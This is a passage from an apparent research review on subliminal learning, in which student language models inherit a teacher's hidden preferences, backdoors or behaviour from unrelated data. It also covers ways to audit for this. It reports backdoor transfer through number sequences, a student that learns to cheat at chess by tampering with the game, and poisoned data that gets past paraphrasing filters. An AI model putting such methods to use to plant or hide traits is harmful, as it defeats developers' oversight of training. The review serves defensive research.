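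The teacher's attitude made a large difference for crimson. Students of a crimson-loving teacher named it as their favourite colour in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of a crimson-hating teacher. The figures for owls were 9% and 0%. Yet even students of the hating teachers were more likely than the base model to choose the owl or crimson as a favourite, with probabilities about 5 to 40 times as high (a rise of 1.6 to 3.7 nats). Sampled answers can miss such a rise, as they did early in Feng's full fine-tuning run.

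The concept therefore seems to pass more reliably than the attitude, though the attitude isn't always lost. The crimson students' answers differ sharply depending on the teacher's attitude, and when Amjith and colleagues matched weight changes against English words, one version of the method ranked "disgusting" first for all 19 students whose teachers were told to hate something. With only a few students per condition, the experiments can't establish why attitude matters for crimson and hardly at all for cats. They do show that an auditor can't infer what the teacher was told from the student's answers alone, since a student that praises cats may have had a teacher that was told to hate them.

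### How numbers change the representation of images

Qwen3-VL's vision encoder turns an image into tokens, which the language model processes together with the text. Training on numbers changes the language model's weights but not the encoder's. Amjith and colleagues measured whether this training shifts the model's representation of unrelated images, such as clouds, toward the student's trait.

For cats, they started with a direction in the base model's activations:

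*d* = (average over cat photos) − (average over photos of other animals)

They then ran 160 unrelated images through the student and the base model, averaged each model's activations, and computed

image shift = [ *h*(student) − *h*(base model) ] · *d* / ‖*d*‖²

A shift of 1, or 100%, would mean that unrelated images had moved toward cats by the full distance between cat photos and photos of other animals.

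Of the 56 students, 53 moved toward their own trait. The average shift was 5.4% for animals and colours, 9.0% for art styles and 23.8% for patterns such as stripes. Students of an unprompted teacher didn't move toward any of the six main traits on average, so training on numbers alone didn't cause the shift. The researchers compared different prompts for two traits, owls and crimson, and the shift was about as large whether the teacher was prompted to love the trait, hate it or only think about it. With 10,000 number sequences, the usual amount in other studies, the average shift for animals and colours was only 0.8%.

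The simplest explanation is that the student adds the same vector to every token, whatever the token represents. Amjith and colleagues estimated this vector with a method similar to the one Blank and colleagues had used for the student vector, averaging the student's change in activations, but over text tokens. Adding it to every token of the base model moved the unrelated images toward the trait by 211% of the student's shift, so a constant vector is more than enough to produce the effect. The overshoot arises partly because the student changes image tokens less than text tokens, and partly because later layers also respond to the vector added at earlier ones.

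The shift is roughly constant across images only along the direction of the trait. Along that direction, the average shift accounts for 81% of the squared shifts of individual images in animal students. Over the whole residual stream, it accounts for 44% of the squared change, and the rest varies from image to image.

The constant vector also resembles the change that the teacher's prompt causes, with a cosine of 0.63. Most of this resemblance is not specific to the trait, because the six main teachers' prompts all cause similar changes, with pairwise cosines of 0.88 to 0.98. But after the researchers removed what the animals had in common and what the colours had in common, every student's vector was closest to its own teacher's. This supports Blank and colleagues' account with a different model and a different kind of test.

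### Why animals appear in generated images and colours do not

Qwen-Image 2.1, a program that generates images from text, uses the same language model to process its prompts. Amjith and colleagues replaced that model with a student and left the rest of the program unchanged. An owl student raised the share of owls by 7.9 percentage points in images for the prompt "A creature of the night." A cat student raised the share of cats by 8.9 points for "My favorite cute creature." The confidence intervals are wide, but the researchers found increases for five animals. Cat students trained with full fine-tuning also made the program draw more cats, so the effect doesn't depend on LoRA.

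The colour students' images barely changed. A crimson student's picture of a dress was nearly identical to the original model's, although the colour students' representations had shifted about as far as the animal students' had. Art styles and patterns didn't appear more often either.

To find out why, Amjith and colleagues measured how the activations change when the prompt names the trait, for example in "A crimson dress." compared with "A dress." They then added this change to a prompt without the name, either spread equally over all the tokens or placed on a single token, with the same total size. A colour appeared when the change was on the noun, and an art style appeared when it was on the word "picture". When spread over every token, the change still produced the right animal but little of the colour. Since a student's constant vector is also spread over every token, it can influence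 which animal the program draws without affecting the colour of a dress.

The student's influence on colour seems to be too weak as well as badly placed. When the researchers put a colour student's own constant vector on the noun, the colour still didn't appear, even at eight times the vector's normal size. This may be because the vector moves the activations only about 3% as far as naming the trait does, so eight times as much would cover roughly a quarter of the distance.

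### Traits that don't show in behaviour

The crimson student names crimson in most of its answers to text questions, but an auditor who looked only at its generated images would conclude that it had inherited nothing. There may also be cases in which no ordinary behavioural test would reveal an inherited trait.

*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* (ICML 2026) describes a possible example. In seven of the eight models tested, the student inherited a tendency to choose a particular letter in multiple-choice questions, regardless of which answer it labelled. The bias ranged from under 0.2 percentage points to about 10, so at the low end it would change fewer than one answer in 500.

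On Qwen2.5-7B, masking the divergence tokens during training cut the bias by a factor of four, to a level that could be noise. The researchers also found a direction in the late layers that steers the model's choice of letter. This is consistent with the evidence for early layers, because Nief and colleagues located the weight changes that start the process, and a direction that affects the answer can appear much later in the network.

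With Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, the researchers found a clear, controllable representation of the bias, but the student didn't choose the letter more often. They conclude that behavioural tests can't certify that a student is free of inherited biases.

The conclusion is sound, but such a hidden representation may or may not matter. The bias might show up under another prompt, as the preference for wolves does, or it might never affect behaviour, like some of the vectors that Blank and colleagues' student models learned from steered teachers. A representation of a trait is therefore a reason to run more tests, but doesn't by itself establish that the student will act on it.

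### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A short prompt can make a model prefer an animal, so such preferences are weak evidence about whether more complex traits can pass through unrelated data. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested four harder cases on Qwen models of 9 to 35 billion parameters. The researchers gave each teacher model a trait through fine-tuning or steering, had it generate data, and then filtered out references to the trait.

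| Trait | Before training | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting an arbitrary function (*R*²) | almost no valid answers | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Counting letters (accuracy) | 27.3% | 44.1% or 59.8% | 97.6% or 95.2% |
| Answering in French after a woman's name | – | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Trying to cheat at chess | 10.9% | 58.3% | nearly always |

The arbitrary function came from a small neural network with random weights that turned four numbers into four others, so no model could have been trained on it before. *R*² is the share of the variation in the correct answers that the predictions explain. The student beat the 0.27 that a simple linear formula reaches, so it had learned something about the function's curvature. But with two other random networks, the students reached only 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formula. The evidence that a student can learn a wholly new nonlinear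 skill therefore comes mainly from one of three functions. All three students did learn to answer in the right format, which the original model almost never used.

The letter-counting result is better supported. The students trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, stayed at 26.6%. The higher student figure comes from a set-up where both teacher and student had LoRA only on their attention layers. When the researchers trained a student from another model family on the teacher's answers, its accuracy hardly changed.

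The French answers are a simple backdoor, because the student has to inherit both the behaviour and its trigger. After training on numbers, the students answered in French only when the prompt contained a woman's name, including names absent from the teacher's training. The three students answered these prompts in French 15.0% to 38.8% of the time.

In the chess test, the opponent is so strong that a model can win only by tampering with the game. Students of a cheating teacher won 43.2% of their games after training on numbers. Students of an unsteered teacher, or of teachers steered with random vectors, tried to cheat no more often than the original model. The rates are rough because each student played 64 games, but all three students of the cheating teacher tried to cheat in at least half of their games.

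These effects are sensitive to the training method. In all the experiments except letter counting, the main results come from students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest next tokens. These probabilities give the student far more information than sampled text, where it would take thousands of samples to estimate that a digit has a probability of 33%. When the student trained on sampled text instead, its *R*² on the random function fell to zero. The backdoor still transferred in one such run, but that run used 4.5 million number sequences, 50 times as many. The backdoor also almost disappeared when the researchers applied rank-8 LoRA to all layers instead of only to attention. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer can happen and make no claim about how often it does in practice.

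They also tested how far the steering account extends by optimising a steering vector directly for each of the two skills and comparing it with the student. On the random function, the vector did as well as the student for whole-number inputs (*R*² of 0.39 and 0.38). When they added a half to every input, the vector's *R*² fell to 0.11 and the student's only to 0.29. On letter counts larger than any in the teacher's training, the best student was 11.1% accurate, while the vector got none right.

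The student had therefore learned something broader than this vector. But the researchers added the vector at only one layer and one token, and they fitted it to the task instead of extracting it from the student. Several vectors at different layers might do better. A single vector can produce a backdoor, since the rest of the network determines how the vector affects each input. In the run with 4.5 million sequences, the teacher's whole backdoor came from one steering vector.

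Some fairly simple traits also don't transfer easily. When Morgulis and Hewitt prompted a teacher to hold an opinion involving several things, such as "AI is superior to humans", the student did not acquire it. How easily a person can describe a trait seems to be a poor guide to whether it will transfer.

### Neighbouring traits

Most experiments test only whether the student inherits the trait named in the teacher's prompt. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Xingyu Zhao and Yiqiao Zhong tested related traits as well. For each teacher trait *z* and each possible answer *z*′, they computed

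gain(*z*, *z*′) = average over questions of log [ P(*z*′) after training / P(*z*′) before training ]

With 30 colours, this gives a table of 900 gains, with a row for each teacher's colour and a column for each student answer. They made such tables for 30 experimental conditions, which covered colours, cities and animals, five open models, and several kinds of training data. In every condition, the gains were concentrated among related traits. Across the conditions, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait in 678 of 900 cases.

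For instance, an emerald-loving teacher raised its student's preference for "green" more than for "emerald". The vermilion teacher was a more extreme case. Its student's log-probability of answering "red" was 10.89 nats higher than a control student's, and "scarlet" was 6.21 nats higher, but "vermilion" was only 0.16 higher. A gain of 10.89 nats multiplies a probability by more than 50,000, so the control student must almost never have answered "red". Relative gains can therefore make changes in rare answers look dramatic. When Zhao and Zhong ranked answers by final probability instead, related answers still often came out ahead.

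Other groups have seen the same tendency. Amjith and colleagues found that "hawk" could gain more than "eagle" in an eagle student, and Nief and colleagues' wolf students often named the wolverine. An auditor who finds that a student has an unusually strong preference for red should therefore consider crimson, scarlet and vermilion as possible sources.

The pattern fits a shared direction better than it fits special pairs of tokens. Zhao and Zhong added each teacher's vector to the base model and measured which answers became more likely. These changes correlated with the students' gains at 0.35 to 0.81 across twelve set-ups. Correlations for measures based on entangled tokens were much lower, with a maximum of 0.44 and many near zero. If the vectors for vermilion and red are similar, moving the student toward one also moves it toward the other. Zhao and Zhong did not intervene on the vectors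 during training, though, so this evidence is correlational.

The specific preference also takes time to emerge. Before training, the model's usual favourite colour was blue. After 43 of 471 training steps, blue had become less likely in students of 29 of the 30 teachers, and most other colours had become more likely. The changes were then so similar that it was hard to tell from them which colour a teacher liked. Differences between the students grew later in training.

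A teacher with two preferences may pass on only one. Zhao and Zhong told teachers to love two colours and compared the resulting students with a control. In 58% of cases where the two colours had opposing vectors, one colour became more likely and the other less likely. This happened in 22% of cases where the vectors were similar.

Students can also pick up a teacher's style of wording. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), teachers with a preference for certain images wrote numerical labels for an unrelated task. Students trained on these labels acquired part of the preference, and the wording of their answers moved closer to the teacher's, even after the researchers removed the animals' names. The effect was small, about three points on a measure of shared words. It was larger when the models being compared had chosen the same image, so shared choices alone do not explain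 the shared wording.

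## Auditing the training data

A developer who finds a hidden preference in a dataset can decide not to train on that data. Reading the data may not reveal the preference. Cloud and colleagues found that neither people nor a language model could reliably tell which trait a teacher model had from its number sequences. Numbers are an extreme case because a list of digits has no meaning to check. With ordinary sentences, a judge can at least confirm that each one means what it should.

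### Paraphrases that keep their meaning

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested this kind of check with GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They gave the teacher the usual prompt about loving an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. They told it to paraphrase faithfully and that its own views were irrelevant. GPT-4o-mini then scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less or contained a word related to the animal. A newer model, GPT-5-mini, checked the accepted paraphrases for dolphins and eagles and rejected only about 2%.

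Students trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases still picked up some of the preferences. They named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of an unprompted teacher did, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The effects for elephants and wolves were between 2 and 3 points, and the effect for owls could be due to chance.

In a second experiment, the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults to dolphins, such as a claim that they are "vicious bullies". Its students named the dolphin 18.1 points more often than control students, who trained on an unprompted teacher's paraphrases of the same insults. This effect was almost as large as before. With eagles, the difference was 12.8 points. The control students hardly differed from the original model, so frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the result.

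The error bars reflect differences between the 50 test questions, not between training runs. No human checked the paraphrases, so some changes in meaning may have slipped through. But Gisler and colleagues found only seven accepted dolphin paraphrases that softened or reversed the insult, about 0.3% of those they checked, and it is hard to see how the meaning of the rest could teach a student to like dolphins. Blank and colleagues filtered their Llama teacher's paraphrases more strictly than their number data, and the preference for tigers still passed to the student.

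Filters of this kind compare meanings, but a teacher can express the same meaning in many ways, and its prompt slightly changes which wording it uses. Having an unbiased model reword everything to erase those differences in wording isn't a dependable defence either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that their poisoned data survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample.

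### Asking a model and measuring its probabilities

If the content of the data doesn't reveal a trait, an auditor might look at how a model processes it. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, averaged a model's activations over 512 number sequences from a steered teacher and subtracted the average over 512 ordinary ones. The difference showed no evidence of the animal the teacher was steered toward, which casts some doubt on screening number data by projecting its activations onto a trait's direction. They also examined the gradients, and write that they probably couldn't have identified the hidden signals without already having the right steering vectors.

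A model's probabilities are more useful. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, had the chat version of OLMo-3-7B write number sequences and short answers to everyday dilemmas under various system prompts, and filtered the answers for anything revealing. Amram then gave the pretrained version of the same model, which has had no training in conversation, a one-paragraph description of each possible author, such as an assistant that loves owls or one that loves trains. The score of a reply is

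log P(reply given description A) − log P(reply given description B)

and the scores of 30 replies are added up. This resembles the score in the earlier discussion of the teacher's outputs, except that it compares two suspicions instead of one trait prompt with none.

For comparison, Amram showed two chat models the actual system prompts and asked which prompt had produced each reply. The results below are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a random set of replies from the first source scores higher than a random set from the second, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

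| Sources to tell apart | Pretrained model's probabilities | Asking the model that wrote the replies | Asking GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves owls or loves trains (numbers) | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Loves owls or loves eagles (numbers) | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Secretly wants to harm the user or has no prompt (text) | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

A model can fail to identify the source of a text when asked, even though a closely related model's probabilities can be used to identify it. The two chat models scored 0.02 and 0.21 when asked to distinguish number sequences written by an owl-loving model from those written by an unprompted one. They separated the sources quite well but in the wrong direction, and an auditor without labelled examples could not know to reverse the answers.

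The pretrained model reached only 0.70 on that last comparison, and it could not use numbers to distinguish a secret wish to harm the user from one to befriend them. With filtered text, it may also respond to ordinary differences in style, since 56% of the owl-loving model's remaining answers used the word "I", compared with 4% of the unprompted model's.

The more serious limitation is that an auditor must already suspect the right preference and describe it specifically. When Amram described an assistant with an unspecified "hidden intention", the method also flagged answers from the model that openly loved owls, because it was mostly detecting that the model had a system prompt of some kind. The scores also overstate the strength of the evidence, so an auditor has to calibrate them before reading them as odds.

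### Why the data points to the teacher's prompt

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu and colleagues try to automatically identify what an auditor should suspect. They search for the system prompt that makes the data most predictable, without changing the model's weights.

Let *s*\* be the teacher's actual prompt and *s* any other system prompt. The loss of *s* is the average negative log probability it gives to the teacher's responses:

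*L*(*s*) = average of −log P(*r* given *s* and *q*)

where *q* is a query and *r* a response drawn from the model with prompt *s*\*. Adding and subtracting log P(*r* given *s*\* and *q*) splits the loss into two parts:

*L*(*s*) = average of −log P(*r* given *s*\* and *q*) + average of log [ P(*r* given *s*\* and *q*) / P(*r* given *s* and *q*) ]

The first part measures how random the teacher's responses are and doesn't depend on *s*. The second part is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero for the teacher's own prompt and never negative, so no prompt can have a lower loss than the one that generated the data.

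The earlier example of a favoured digit shows how this works. With the trait, the teacher writes the digit 33% of the time. A prompt that also gives it a probability of 0.33 has a loss of

−0.33 log 0.33 − 0.67 log 0.67 ≈ 0.634

A neutral prompt that gives the trait a probability of 0.30 has a loss of 0.636. A prompt that exaggerates the trait and gives it a probability of 0.40 has an even higher loss, 0.645. The prompt with the lowest loss is therefore the one that best fits the data, which isn't necessarily the most extreme one.

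Hu and colleagues also argue that the best prompt is unique, because two different prompts almost never give exactly the same probabilities. Uniqueness matters less in practice, because prompts like "You love cats" and "You adore cats" could have nearly equal losses. An auditor can therefore hope to recover the prompt's meaning, but probably not its wording.

Real datasets break several of the proof's assumptions. The proof averages over everything the teacher could write, but a dataset contains only a finite sample. The proof also assumes that each token is drawn from the model's full probability distribution, but Hu and colleagues generated their Qwen data with the usual settings, which exclude unlikely tokens and discourage repetition. Filters also remove some responses. Any of these could make a different prompt fit the data slightly better than the true one. If the teacher acquired its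 trait through fine-tuning or steering, there may be no true prompt.

### How SALVE searches for a prompt

Even if the true prompt has the lowest loss, trying every prompt is impossible. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵⁰ prompts of 30 tokens, roughly the length used in these experiments. Hu and colleagues approximate the search with a method called SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization).

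SALVE starts with a soft prompt, a set of 128 vectors that replace the system prompt's token embeddings. The vectors are initially random, and gradient descent adjusts them for 2,500 steps to lower the loss on the dataset. The result works like a prompt, but people can't read it because the vectors don't have to match any real tokens.

The next step, verbalization, turns the soft prompt into words. The program puts the soft prompt in place of the system prompt and uses one of four handwritten requests to ask the same model to repeat its system prompt. The program also writes the start of the model's answer, for example an opening quotation mark. The model often describes the soft prompt surprisingly well, although it is not well understood why. At other times it gives a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant" or repeats the request.

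To filter out the bad answers, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time with a beam search:

1. Keep four partial prompts, all empty at the start.
2. Sample 16 possible next sentences for each, which gives 64 candidates.
3. Use each candidate as the system prompt and compute its loss on 256 training examples.
4. Keep the four candidates with the lowest loss, and repeat for 12 rounds.

The program returns the candidate with the lowest loss from any round. The search works because the loss of a prompt's opening sentences usually predicts the loss of the whole prompt, so the program can drop poor candidates early.

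### What the losses mean

Hu and colleagues first tested SALVE on number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. They ran it five times on each dataset and compared it with other methods of finding prompts. The last column below shows how often the original model names the animal when given the recovered prompt.

| Prompt | Loss per token | Runs that name the animal | Animal named by the model with this prompt |
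|---|---|---|---|
| True prompt | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| Qwen's default prompt | 0.516 | – | 5% |
| No prompt | 0.523 | – | 4% |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |

LARGO, SALVE's forerunner, also verbalizes a soft prompt, but without the beam search. GBDA and GCG search directly for tokens that lower the loss, and OPRO uses GPT-5.4-mini to propose prompts and revise them based on their losses. Four more methods, not in the table, also never produced the animal's name.

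The true prompt's loss of 0.410 nats per token corresponds to a typical token probability of e^(−0.410), or about 66%, compared with 60% for the default prompt and 65% for SALVE's prompts. These small differences accumulate over a reply. The true prompt makes a typical 40-token reply e^(40 × 0.106) ≈ 70 times as likely as the default prompt does. SALVE's prompts make it about 24 times as likely as the default does, so the true prompt makes it only about 3 times as likely as SALVE's prompts do.

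SALVE closes about three quarters of the gap between the default and the true prompt (0.079 of 0.106 nats per token). The remaining 0.027 nats per token would add up to thousands of nats over 10,000 replies, so the data contains plenty of evidence that SALVE's prompt isn't the best one, but the search doesn't find a better one.

The default prompt is only 0.007 better than no prompt, which suggests that merely having a system prompt accounts for little of the gap. A prompt about loving a different animal would be a stronger comparison, because part of the gap might come from the true prompt's enthusiasm rather than from the animal.

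A low loss also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. GBDA's prompts fit the data almost as well as LARGO's, but they are strings of unrelated words and code fragments. Its best prompt for the cat data contains "Animals likes" and "loving", but few auditors would infer cats from that. SALVE's best prompt for the same data describes an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Verbalization seems to explain the difference. The beam search hardly matters in this simple setting, since sampling a similar number of complete verbalizations and keeping the best one also named the animal in 18 of 20 runs.

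When the teacher was prompted to use only the digits 6 and 7, OPRO found the rule in all five runs, so a weak search alone doesn't explain its failure on the cat data. There it proposed a "strict numeric puzzle solver", which is a reasonable description of what a reader sees.

### Traits that are in the data but not in the student

SALVE recovered the animal even from the numbers that had barely changed the Llama students. Amram found something similar with OLMo, where students trained on numbers from the teacher that preferred owls named the owl at most 2% of the time, although the pretrained model could recognise those numbers.

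A recovered prompt therefore describes what the data favours, but the student may have learned only part of that, or something else. The 88% in the table was measured on the original model with SALVE's text in its prompt, not on a student. A positive result is still a good reason to reject the data or test the student more thoroughly, because a student trained on the same data with a different recipe may show the preference.

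Every prompted teacher in these experiments was told to love its animal. Students of cat-hating teachers can also come to name cats as their favourite, so an auditor would want to know which attitude the teacher had. In principle the loss should distinguish "You hate cats" from "You love cats", but the experiments don't show whether SALVE would find the right one.

### Mixed data, steered teachers and real preferences

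Training datasets usually combine several sources, so Hu and colleagues replaced part of the Qwen data with random numbers or with numbers from an unprompted teacher. SALVE began to name the animal at about the same proportion of original data at which the students' preference began to rise. This is encouraging, but the added data also consisted of number sequences. A few biased examples among code, conversations and mathematics would be harder to find, because the best single prompt would probably describe the rest of the data.

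SALVE was less successful with steered teachers. Over nine animals and three models, it named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs (14 of 36 on Qwen, 5 on Llama and 3 on OLMo). In another 36 runs, the search worked as intended but rejected a candidate prompt that named the animal, because a different candidate had a lower loss. A steering vector can change a model in ways that no short text describes well.

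Even 22 is a generous count, because the researchers counted any prompt that contained the animal's name as a success. One success for dogs is a request for a sentence using "dog, cat, owner, park, play". One for eagles repeatedly lists eagles, owls, falcons and hawks. An auditor who didn't know the answer might have guessed cats in the first case and birds of prey in the second.

SALVE did better on ordinary preference data that had been selected with a small OLMo model to favour sycophancy or misalignment. Here the search minimised the DPO loss. To evaluate the recovered prompts, Hu and colleagues showed each one to Claude Sonnet 5 and had it predict five ways in which training on the data might change a model. The same model then judged whether any prediction matched the trait. On average, at least one prediction matched 65% of the time for sycophancy and 75% for misalignment. The search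 also worked across model families. For example, a search using Qwen recovered a prompt about an entity "whose sole purpose is to spread misery and cause suffering".

Hu and colleagues also applied SALVE to ciphered attacks, in which someone first teaches a model a code with harmless examples and then fine-tunes it on harmful examples written in that code. They report that, on models of 14 and 31 billion parameters, SALVE recovered prompts that describe the harmful instructions in plain language.

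### False alarms, access and cost

Most of these tests measure whether SALVE finds a trait that the researchers know is there. An auditor also needs to know how often it reports a trait that is absent. The best evidence comes from preference pairs chosen at random. On these, SALVE almost always returned generic prompts, and Claude's predictions almost never matched sycophancy or misalignment. The exception was a run that returned an empty prompt, where the predictions still matched sycophancy 40% of the time, presumably because sycophancy is a common guess. A match for a commonly guessed trait is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

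That control covers two traits and about 15 runs. Hu and colleagues don't report how often SALVE names *some* animal when the number sequences come from a teacher with no preference. The rate may not be negligible, since the verbalizing model sometimes makes things up. One of Qwen's prompts for the data selected for sycophancy includes the statement that most of its inside jokes "will be about cats". An auditor looking for animal preferences could easily have mistaken this for evidence of one.

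An auditor can guard against such errors by running SALVE several times and also running it on similar data from an unprompted teacher. Amram suggests combining the two methods. If SALVE proposes cats, the auditor can write the same prompt for dogs and owls and compare how well each predicts the data. Neither paper tests this combination, but it would check the animal separately from the tone of the prompt.

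SALVE needs a model's weights, because training the soft prompt requires gradients. The proof also assumes that this model is the teacher without its prompt, so an outsider who has only the data can't apply it directly. The student's developer has the right weights if the student starts from the teacher's base model, and number sequences are unlikely to pass on the trait to a student that starts from a different model. With ordinary text, a model from another family can still be useful. Qwen's pretrained model separated OLMo's secretly harmful answers from OLMo's unprompted ones with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.94 for OLMo's own pretrained model.

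SALVE needs a modest amount of computing time. On a 7-billion-parameter model with 10,000 examples, one run took about 1.5 hours on an A100, a graphics processor common in AI research, while GCG took 4 hours. SALVE also doesn't require training a student, whereas Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for unknown traits by training students on several datasets from one teacher and isolating the weight change that the students share.

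## Comparing the fine-tuned model's activations and weights with the base model's

SALVE requires the training data, which an auditor who downloads a fine-tuned model often doesn't have. If the base model is also available, the auditor can look for the preference in the difference between the two models' activations on the same text, or between their weights.

### Averaging the difference on unrelated text

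Blank and colleagues computed the student vector on requests for numbers, the kind of text the student had trained on. An auditor may not know what that text was. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that random web text can work too. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs 10,000 web texts through both models and averages the difference at each of the first five tokens:

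δⱼ = average over texts of [ *h*ⱼ(fine-tuned model) − *h*ⱼ(base model) ]

where *j* is the token's position and *h* is the residual stream at the middle layer. Most of what is specific to one text averages out, which leaves the shift that fine-tuning adds whatever the text is about. Later tokens carry the same trace, though generally a weaker one.

To turn δ into words, the researchers use the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to δ as if it were the model's last hidden state and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Patchscope worked better. For this technique, the researchers give the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats a few words after arrows (man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello) and ends in a question mark. They replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ, and the model tends to continue the pattern with a word for whatever δ represents. They try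 30 scales, and a second language model picks the one that gives the most coherent list of tokens. Depending on the model and its training, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens at the best position were related to the subject of the fine-tuning.

The researchers also add δ to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token while it answers 20 ordinary prompts. The model already contains this shift, so adding more of it exaggerates what the model learned in fine-tuning. They use roughly the highest strength that keeps the answers coherent.

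### Letting an agent interpret the difference

To test whether these word lists and exaggerated answers are useful, Minder and colleagues gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. They used 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known trait in order to test audits. Twenty had each learned a false fact, such as wrong advice on baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had been trained on bad medical advice, reckless sports tips or risky investment advice, and six on a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word. The last was one of Cloud and colleagues' student models, a Qwen2.5-7B that had acquired a preference for cats by training on numbers.

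The agent could also ask both the base model and the fine-tuned one a limited number of questions. For comparison, a chat-only agent got ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and up to 50 questions. Another language model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 (nothing correct) to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required details.

| What the agent had | Grade 2 or better | Grade 4 or better |
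|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, with 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The advantage remained when the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and added other models as graders. Chat alone was enough for the secret-word models because their replies openly describe the game.

For the cat student, Patchscope's ten likeliest tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". These words had very little probability because one formatting symbol had 95% of it, but the theme is clear if the symbols are ignored. With δ added, the student answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by offering "a cozy cat coffee". Without asking any questions, the agent concluded that the model had learned to love cats.

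The cat student bears more directly on inherited preferences than the other 32 cases do. A model trained on thousands of documents about cakes may simply have become more likely to write the words in them. The cat student never saw the word "cat" in training, so the trace must come from the shift it inherited. But it is only one student, and Minder and colleagues chose it because it was the only open model they knew of with a reliable preference learned from numbers, so auditors can't use it to estimate a success rate for weaker preferences.

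The auditor doesn't need the exact model from which the fine-tuning started. For five false facts on two models, Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original pretrained model, before any chat training. The difference then also included all the effects of chat training, but the agent did about as well as before.

### What other training data does to the trace

That last result also made Minder and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning had left an unnaturally strong trace, because 40,000 documents about cakes had obscured the effects of the model's entire chat training. They think the trace is a form of overfitting. When every training example is about the same subject, a model can reduce its error by representing that subject whatever the input.

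They tested this by resetting the fine-tuned model's component along δ to its value in the base model, the same kind of replacement that Blank and colleagues used on the student vector. This made all three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, but it made Qwen and Llama better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the constant shift interferes there. Gemma became slightly worse at predicting web text, about as much as when the researchers replaced unrelated components. They think fine-tuning had changed Gemma's representations so much that almost any replacement disrupted the model.

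If uniform data causes the trace, varied data should weaken it. The researchers trained three small models on 40,000 documents that asserted a false fact, mixed with up to twice as many ordinary web texts. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the trace a good deal. With equal numbers of web texts and documents, no agent averaged above grade 2 in any setting.

In the small Llama model, the false belief weakened along with the trace, so an auditor would have had less to find. In the small Qwen and Gemma models, the belief weakened much less as the trace faded, so a trait can survive in a model after this method has stopped revealing it. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment with number sequences, so it is unknown whether a preference for cats would outlast its trace in the same way.

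Minder and colleagues conclude that the traces in these model organisms are stronger than an auditor would find after realistic training, so their success rates are best read as an upper limit on what an auditor could expect. They advise anyone who builds model organisms to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the trait.

The auditor needs the weights of both models, or at least full access to their activations, but no training data. It is less clear what the method returns when a model has no trait, because all 33 model organisms had one. The closest test was ordinary chat training, which left little or no readable trace. That is reassuring, but an auditor whose student model was trained on a teacher's numbers needs to know what the method finds when the teacher had no preference. The method can be expected to produce an occasional false theme, for two reasons. It rescales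 δ to a standard length, so a tiny shift is tested at the same size as a large one. It also chooses the most coherent of 30 word lists, which favours lists that look meaningful.

### Scoring words against the weight update

An auditor can also examine the change in the weights without using the activations. Nief and colleagues found that the sizes of the terms in a LoRA update don't show which term encodes the preference. The weight lens in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* instead identifies the words the update points toward.

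The method first requires a direction for each candidate word. Amjith and colleagues run four short phrases that end in the word (such as "This is a cat") through the base model and average the activations at the last token. They then subtract the average for the other candidates and scale the result to length 1. The resulting direction, *τ*, represents how the base model's activations for "cat" differ from those for the other candidates.

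For an input *x*, the update Δ*W* to a weight matrix adds Δ*W* *x* to the output. How far this moves the output toward the word is

*τ*ᵀ(Δ*W* *x*) = (*τ*ᵀΔ*W*) *x*

The list *τ*ᵀΔ*W* therefore records how strongly each number in the input pushes the output along the word's direction. Its squared length measures the push over all inputs at once, and the word's score is the sum of these squared lengths:

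*s*(word) = Σ ‖*τ*ᵀΔ*W*‖²

The sum runs over the matrices that write to the residual stream, two in each of nine later layers.

In an invented example, a single update has the rows (2, 4) and (1, 2), "cat" has the direction (1, 0), and "spoon" has the direction (0, 1).

| Word | *τ*ᵀΔ*W* | Score |
|---|---|---|
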